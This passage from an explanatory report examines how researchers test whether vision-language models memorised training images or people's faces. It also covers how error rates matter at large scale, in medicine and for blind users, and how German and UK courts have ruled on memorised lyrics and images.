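| Matched COCO images | 0.515 | 9.3% | 0.490 | 8.3% |

The classifier's success shows that a membership test could have used these differences, but not that it did. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the membership tests on pairs of groups with the same membership status. Li's score separated COCO photographs from other web images with an AUC of 0.848 when all the images came from the training data, and new Flickr photographs from DALL-E pictures with an AUC of 0.799 when none did. Both figures are higher than those in the table, even though the groups in each pair did not differ in membership.

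Members and non-members in the matched comparison came from COCO's training and test portions. None of the membership tests exceeded an AUC of 0.60 on any of four open models. Even classifiers with access to the models' internal embeddings mostly stayed below 0.65, and using larger versions of one model, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, didn't improve detection.

In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) built their own version of LLaVA from public data, so that they knew which images it had trained on. They chose 6,000 images, half of them training images, and matched the two halves by source and period. Ten variants of existing tests for detecting training images had AUCs between 0.407 and 0.527, and detected at most 7.8% of the training images at a 5% false positive rate. The lowest AUC may reflect an imperfect match between the two halves. Reversing that test's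 predictions would give 0.593, and a classifier that used only the images scored 0.583 on the same set. The study covered one model of 7 billion parameters and no tests that use a model's internals.

### What still works with matched data

These negative results apply to single images from very large training sets, where a model processes most images only once or a few times. Zhu and colleagues found that membership tests remain useful in three other situations: after fine-tuning with several passes through the data, when the tester has the original training text, and when the tester has a set of images that were either all in the training data or all outside it.

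Membership in the training data is easier to detect for a set of images than for a single image, because averaging the scores reduces noise. Suppose training images (members) score 0.2 standard deviations higher than non-members on average, and scores follow a bell curve. The AUC is then 0.56 for single images, 0.76 for the average of 25 images and 0.92 for the average of 100. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC above 0.8 on LLaVA with sets of five. But averaging equally amplifies differences in age or source, so this method also depends on the compared data coming from the same distribution.

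When matched data aren't available, a second model can serve as a control. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats its test on a model that trained on entirely different data. Any success on this second model must come from differences between the datasets, so only the additional success on the original model counts as evidence.

Tests that use reference models also detect real signs that an example was in the training data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied one of the strongest of these tests to text-only models with up to 1 billion parameters. The test worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. New tests for vision-language models continue to appear, such as the one in *Revealing Training Data Exposure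 in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026), and they need the same controls.

### Recognising a person by name

In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model had learned who a person is, which may matter more to that person than any one photograph. They gave CLIP up to 30 photographs of an actor and had it choose among 1,000 names. If it usually chose the right one, they concluded that the training data had contained pictures of that person with their name. The test photographs did not need to be in the training data.

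On models that OpenCLIP's developers had trained on LAION-400M, the test identified at least 69% of the people who appeared in the data fewer than 300 times, and it gave no false positives. But the researchers had found only eight people who were not in the data. If the real false positive rate were 30%, testing eight such people would still give no false positives about 6% of the time.

Their second experiment is more reliable. They added named pictures of 100 actors to a collection of 2.8 million pairs, trained CLIP models on it, and used another 100 actors from the same source as non-members. With 75 pictures of each person in the data, the test found more than 95% of the members, with a false positive rate below 1.8%. With 10 pictures each it found about two-thirds, and with a single picture 24.9%, in one of the three model designs.

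The old-versus-new objection doesn't apply here because both groups of actors came from the same source. The test detects a learned link between a face and a name, but can't show which photograph the link came from. These were also small models from 2022, and the result doesn't show how often a current chatbot could identify a private individual.

### Proof, harm and missing evidence

Even a test that works on average may not prove anything about a particular picture. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often mistake close neighbours of a training item for the item itself. An accused company could use such errors to challenge the evidence in court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a convincing proof needs a known false positive rate,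 which requires knowing how the model would respond if it had not trained on the data. Nobody can find this out without retraining the model or knowing its training set.

They suggest three sounder kinds of evidence: specially planted data, watermarks and successful extraction. For example, a photographer could randomly choose one of 1,000 codes and publish it in a caption. If a model later assigns that code a higher probability than any of the other 999, the chance of this happening without the model having trained on the caption is one in 1,000. This only works for people who planned ahead, so extraction is the main option for data already on the web.

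Extraction seldom succeeds, but an average rate is a poor measure of harm. Even at Donut's 1.4%, one disclosure can harm the person whose name or travel destination is recovered. The fact that someone's data was used for training can also be sensitive. Hintersdorf and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the records of patients with a particular disease, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis.

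Failing to extract something from a model doesn't prove that the model hasn't stored it, as Wen and colleagues found with the numbers printed on portraits. Pinto and colleagues recovered nothing when they replaced the documents with plain black, white or grey images, but they recovered some of the memorised answers when they paired the same questions with unrelated documents. Training a model to decline to answer changes its output, but the answers may remain in its parameters.

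An AUC near 0.5 is also possible when a model has strongly memorised a few items. Suppose that 1% of training images score higher than every non-member, and the other 99% are indistinguishable from non-members. The AUC would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.505, which can't be reliably distinguished from chance using a few thousand images. In a training set of 400 million images, that 1% would be 4 million images.

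## Evidence from real use, and why the stakes rise with spread

The more people use a model, the more harm even a rare error can do. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers in early 2026. On 28 July, The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to one billion weekly users, seven months later than planned. OpenAI has since announced, according to CTV News, that its models reach "more than one billion active users" and over two million businesses. In that announcement, OpenAI didn't specify how recently someone must have used a model to count as active, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the weekly ones.

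Companies rarely publish how many people upload images, and none of these figures includes it. Suppose 1% of a billion weekly users ask one question about a picture each week, and the model gets one in 1,000 of these questions wrong. That would be 10,000 wrong answers a week, or 200,000 if 20% of users ask such a question. People outside the company can't tell which estimate is closer without knowing the share of users who upload images, even if they know the exact error rate.

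The error rate in real use is also hard to measure. Benchmarks come with an answer key, but when someone asks a model about a photo of a rash or a gas bill, usually nobody records the correct answer. Medicine is a partial exception, because doctors often check the result.

### Medicine

In an early study, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024), Jin, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 picture quizzes from a medical journal. It chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians. They also asked it to explain its answers, and 35.5% of its right answers came with a flawed explanation, most often one that misdescribed the image. So it gave both a right answer and a sound explanation for only about 53% of the questions.

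A flawed explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its answer without the image, since its written reasoning may not reflect how it got there. But a doctor who relies on the explanation to check the diagnosis would be misled either way. The quizzes also included a written description of each case, which alone may have suggested some of the answers.

Jonathan Huang and colleagues studied actual hospital work rather than quizzes in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025). Radiologists at an American hospital network received draft reports from a model the network had built to read X-rays. They averaged 160 seconds per report with the drafts and 189 seconds without them, a 15.5% reduction. Other radiologists reviewed a sample of the reports and found no difference in clinical accuracy.

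In a second part of the study, the model screened 97,651 X-rays for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed attention. It flagged 72.7% of these cases and left 99.9% of the other X-rays unflagged. This is closer to testing how the model handles exceptions in real use, because nearly all the X-rays showed no such finding. The model missed about a quarter of the cases, but we can't tell from these figures whether the air around the lung was too faint for it to detect or whether it favoured the usual reading despite visible evidence.

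The accuracy result applies to radiologists working with the model, who could correct a bad draft before anyone acted on it. It doesn't show how accurate the model would be alone, or how accurate a general chatbot would be when a patient uploads an X-ray at home. Clinical studies also take time. This one collected its data in late 2023 and early 2024 and appeared in June 2025, when the leading general models were much newer than those available during data collection.

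### Pictures that the tests did not cover

Wide use raises the stakes partly because users' pictures differ from test pictures. In *Frontiers of multimodal learning*, Microsoft gives an example from research on CLIP. In zero-shot classification, CLIP recognised 92.9% of pacifiers when a baby was in the picture, but only 30.8% when one wasn't. Even when CLIP was right, the parts of the image that most affected its answer were often the baby's face or the background.

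With such a difference, a model's accuracy depends on who is taking the pictures. If q is the share of pictures that include a baby, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 92.9\% \times q + 30.8\% \times (1 - q)$$

On a test in which 90% of the pictures include a baby, CLIP would score about 87%. If a parent used the same model to look for a lost pacifier under the sofa, perhaps 20% of the pictures would include a baby, and accuracy would be about 43%. A good average on a test therefore doesn't guarantee a good one in use, unless the mixture of pictures is similar.

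The gap is much larger than the 14 points Qu and Xie found between common and uncommon pairings, probably because this example was chosen to illustrate the problem. The example also comes from an early CLIP model, so it is weak evidence of the error rate of a current chatbot.

Web collections contain few pictures like the ones blind people take. Blind people can't check the framing or lighting, and some of the objects they photograph, such as white canes and braille displays, are rare in ordinary pictures. Microsoft describes assistance for people with disabilities as a safety-critical use for which web data are scarce.

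In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2024), Massiceti, Longden and colleagues tested 25 versions of CLIP and found that accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower on pictures taken by blind and low-vision users than on pictures from the web. The models had trouble with objects used by disabled people, with poor lighting, and with descriptions that used words for touch instead of sight. The researchers also found that the captions of three large training sets rarely mentioned such objects, which fits the link between frequency and accuracy that Udandarao and colleagues found.

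A sighted user who asks how many legs a five-legged dog has can see that "four" is wrong, but a blind user who asks which of two medicine bottles contains the painkillers may have no other way to find out. The same error rate therefore does more harm to blind users, and on this evidence their error rate is also higher.

### Errors that several products share

When many products use the same encoder or base model, they tend to make the same errors. ImageBind took its image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, and LLaVA took its image encoder from CLIP. Two images that CLIP encodes almost identically may therefore be hard for every system built on it to distinguish.

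Massiceti and colleagues found signs of this in three systems that use CLIP: OWL-ViT, which locates objects; CLIPSeg, which outlines them; and DALL-E 2, which generates images. They gave examples from each system of the same disadvantage for content related to disability, but these examples don't measure how often the systems' errors coincide.

Coinciding errors matter most when someone uses one model to check another. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of images, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The share of images on which both are wrong is

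$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

with p = 0.05. Out of 10,000 images, both models would be wrong on 25 if their errors were unrelated, on about 260 if the correlation were 0.5, and on 500 if it were 1. In the last case, the second model would be useless as a check.

Using products from different companies may not solve the problem. The five models in the test by Vo and colleagues came from three companies, yet nearly all their wrong leg counts were the usual number for the animal. Someone who checked one model's wrong answer about the five-legged dog by asking another would usually have got the same answer. The models may share undisclosed training data or components, but that isn't needed to explain the shared error, because a model would learn from any large collection of text and pictures that dogs have four legs.

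### Outputs and test questions that become training data

Third, spread raises the stakes because one model's output can become training data for the next. Developers sometimes do this on purpose. For example, LLaVA was trained partly on text written by GPT-4, in which the counts were often wrong.

It can also happen by accident. A 2025 German judgment against OpenAI describes one possible route. ChatGPT users can create public links to conversations, search engines can index these links, and OpenAI's training data include text collected from public web pages. The judgment doesn't establish that any particular conversation entered the training data this way.

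The five-legged dog shows how such reuse could entrench an error. If a developer used the models from the dog test to write questions and answers about the number of legs in 1,000 pictures of five-legged mammals, only about 25 of the answers would be correct. A new model trained on the results would learn from the other 975 or so to give the wrong number, usually four.

Experiments provide evidence of a broader effect in text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before. The later models lost the rare parts of the original data first. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse. Real developers add new human-written material and filter what they collect, so the version with no original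 text is a poor forecast of what will happen to their models. The experiment still shows that rare cases are most at risk, and these are also the cases in which models overgeneralise.

Published tests enter training data the same way other web pages do. More developers and websites lead to more copies of the questions, which makes a later model's score harder to interpret. Keeping a test private prevents this, but then outsiders can't check its labels for mistakes.

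### Memorised works in court

Courts have begun to decide how the law treats memorisation. GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled mostly in GEMA's favour in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), roughly "unlawful copying through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model".

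The lyrics were in the training data of both models in the case, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers asked questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" and "What is the chorus?", without letting the chatbot search the web. The chatbot responded with altered versions of the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the court found that large parts were nearly identical to the originals, and too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

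The lawyers didn't use a reference model, which researchers normally need to show memorisation, but this hardly matters for long passages. Even if a model that had never trained on a song predicted each next word correctly half the time, it would get 50 words in a row right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

Popular lyrics appear on many websites, so the relevant unit of memorisation for copyright is the song rather than a single web page. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the unit was likewise a person rather than a single portrait.

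LG München I held that the memorised lyrics were copies in the legal sense, because the model's parameters fixed them in a physical form from which a user could make them readable again. GEMA didn't have to show where in the model a song was stored. German law permits some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court held that this exception covers copies made to assemble training data, but not copies made in the model during training.

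The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in the chatbot's answers. Responsibility could pass to a user who provoked an infringing answer, but not when the prompts were this simple. However, some of the lawyers' queries went to custom versions of the chatbot whose instructions described it as an expert able to reproduce all song lyrics correctly and completely.

Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI has appealed, arguing that the ruling misunderstands how the models work. In the company's view, they learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve. But a model can do both. If the learned relationships make one song's lyrics far more probable than any other sequence of words, a short question can be enough to make the model reproduce them.

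The same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. This case is more relevant to multimodal models because Suno turns text into sound. GEMA entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but did not specify the melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO* reports that the court found unlawful copying in the training, the model and the resulting music.

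Suno had argued that the detailed prompts narrowed the possible results, and that any similarities came from general patterns. Lyrics do limit a tune's rhythm, since each syllable needs a note, but they leave the pitches open. If the output reproduces a recognisable melody, the model most likely learned the link between those words and that melody from its training data. Here a text prompt brought out a memorised work in audio, just as a portrait can lead a model to produce a memorised name.

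### The London ruling on images

The High Court of Justice in London reached a different result about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. The photo agency Getty Images had accused the company of training the model on millions of Getty's pictures. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), decided a week before the first Munich ruling, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the remaining copyright claim.

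Getty had dropped its two more direct claims during the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that the claim about copying during training lacked support because the evidence suggested the copying took place on servers outside the United Kingdom. Getty said it dropped the claim about generated images because Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question. The remaining question was whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model there.

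Smith held that it had not, finding that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns and features (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The Munich court, unlike the London court, treated a model's parameters as a copy.

| Case | Evidence from the model's output | Is the model a copy? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | Lyrics, mostly from short questions | Yes | OpenAI appealed |
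| Getty v Stability AI, London, November 2025 | Getty dropped this claim | No | Getty appealed |
| GEMA v Suno, Munich, July 2026 | Music, from lyrics, title and style | Yes | Ruling open to appeal when issued |

The rulings differ partly because the laws differ, but the evidence differed too. The Munich judges could compare the lyrics with what the chatbot produced. Smith did not have to decide whether Stable Diffusion had reproduced any of Getty's photographs, so her ruling is weak evidence that image generators memorise nothing.

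Getty won a small part of its trademark claim because some generated pictures carried its watermark. Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* reported that Smith said she could not determine that this was widespread. A model can reproduce the watermark without memorising any single photograph. Because the watermark appears on a great many pictures, a model can overgeneralise by learning it as a general feature of stock photographs and then adding it to a new picture that has nothing to do with Getty.

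In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she described as a new question of law with a real prospect of success (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that a Hungarian case before the EU's highest court, C-250/25, may also clarify some of the questions behind the Munich ruling.

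### What developers must publish in the EU

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if outsiders knew what was in the training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027.

In the European Commission's template for the summary, developers report the types of data, such as text and images, their approximate amounts, and the names of large public datasets. For data collected from the web, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer.

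A photographer could learn from such a list that a developer had collected data from a site that hosts her pictures, but not whether a particular picture was collected. Researchers also can't use the summaries to count the images that show a wormsnake, or to check whether a test question was in the data. The new rules therefore change little for the audits and memorisation tests that depend on individual items.

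### Does wide use also correct errors?

Wider use plausibly makes models safer, because more users find more errors and their subscriptions pay for repairs. A mistake that occurs once in a million questions might not appear in a laboratory test of 10,000, but it would occur about ten times in a week with ten million questions. Shared components could also help, since correcting one encoder can improve every product that adopts the new version.

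Some evidence supports this. The best scores on Vo and colleagues' altered pictures have risen steeply since the first tests in 2025. Massiceti and colleagues found that as few as five example images could reduce CLIP's disadvantage for blind users in some situations. By December 2025, Stability had retired all the versions of its model at issue in the Getty case.

But in each of these cases, someone noticed the error and could document it. Users can report only the errors they recognise, and a wrong answer that matches what people expect is easy to miss. A radiologist may catch such an error in a draft report, but a patient or a blind user often can't. Repairs can also fix only part of the problem. Blocking a prompt, as Stability agreed to do, closes one route to an image without changing what the model has learned, and a better score on a public test may come from training on similar pictures.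 Developers could provide stronger evidence by publishing how often users upload images, how often they report errors, and whether those errors become rarer in later models.
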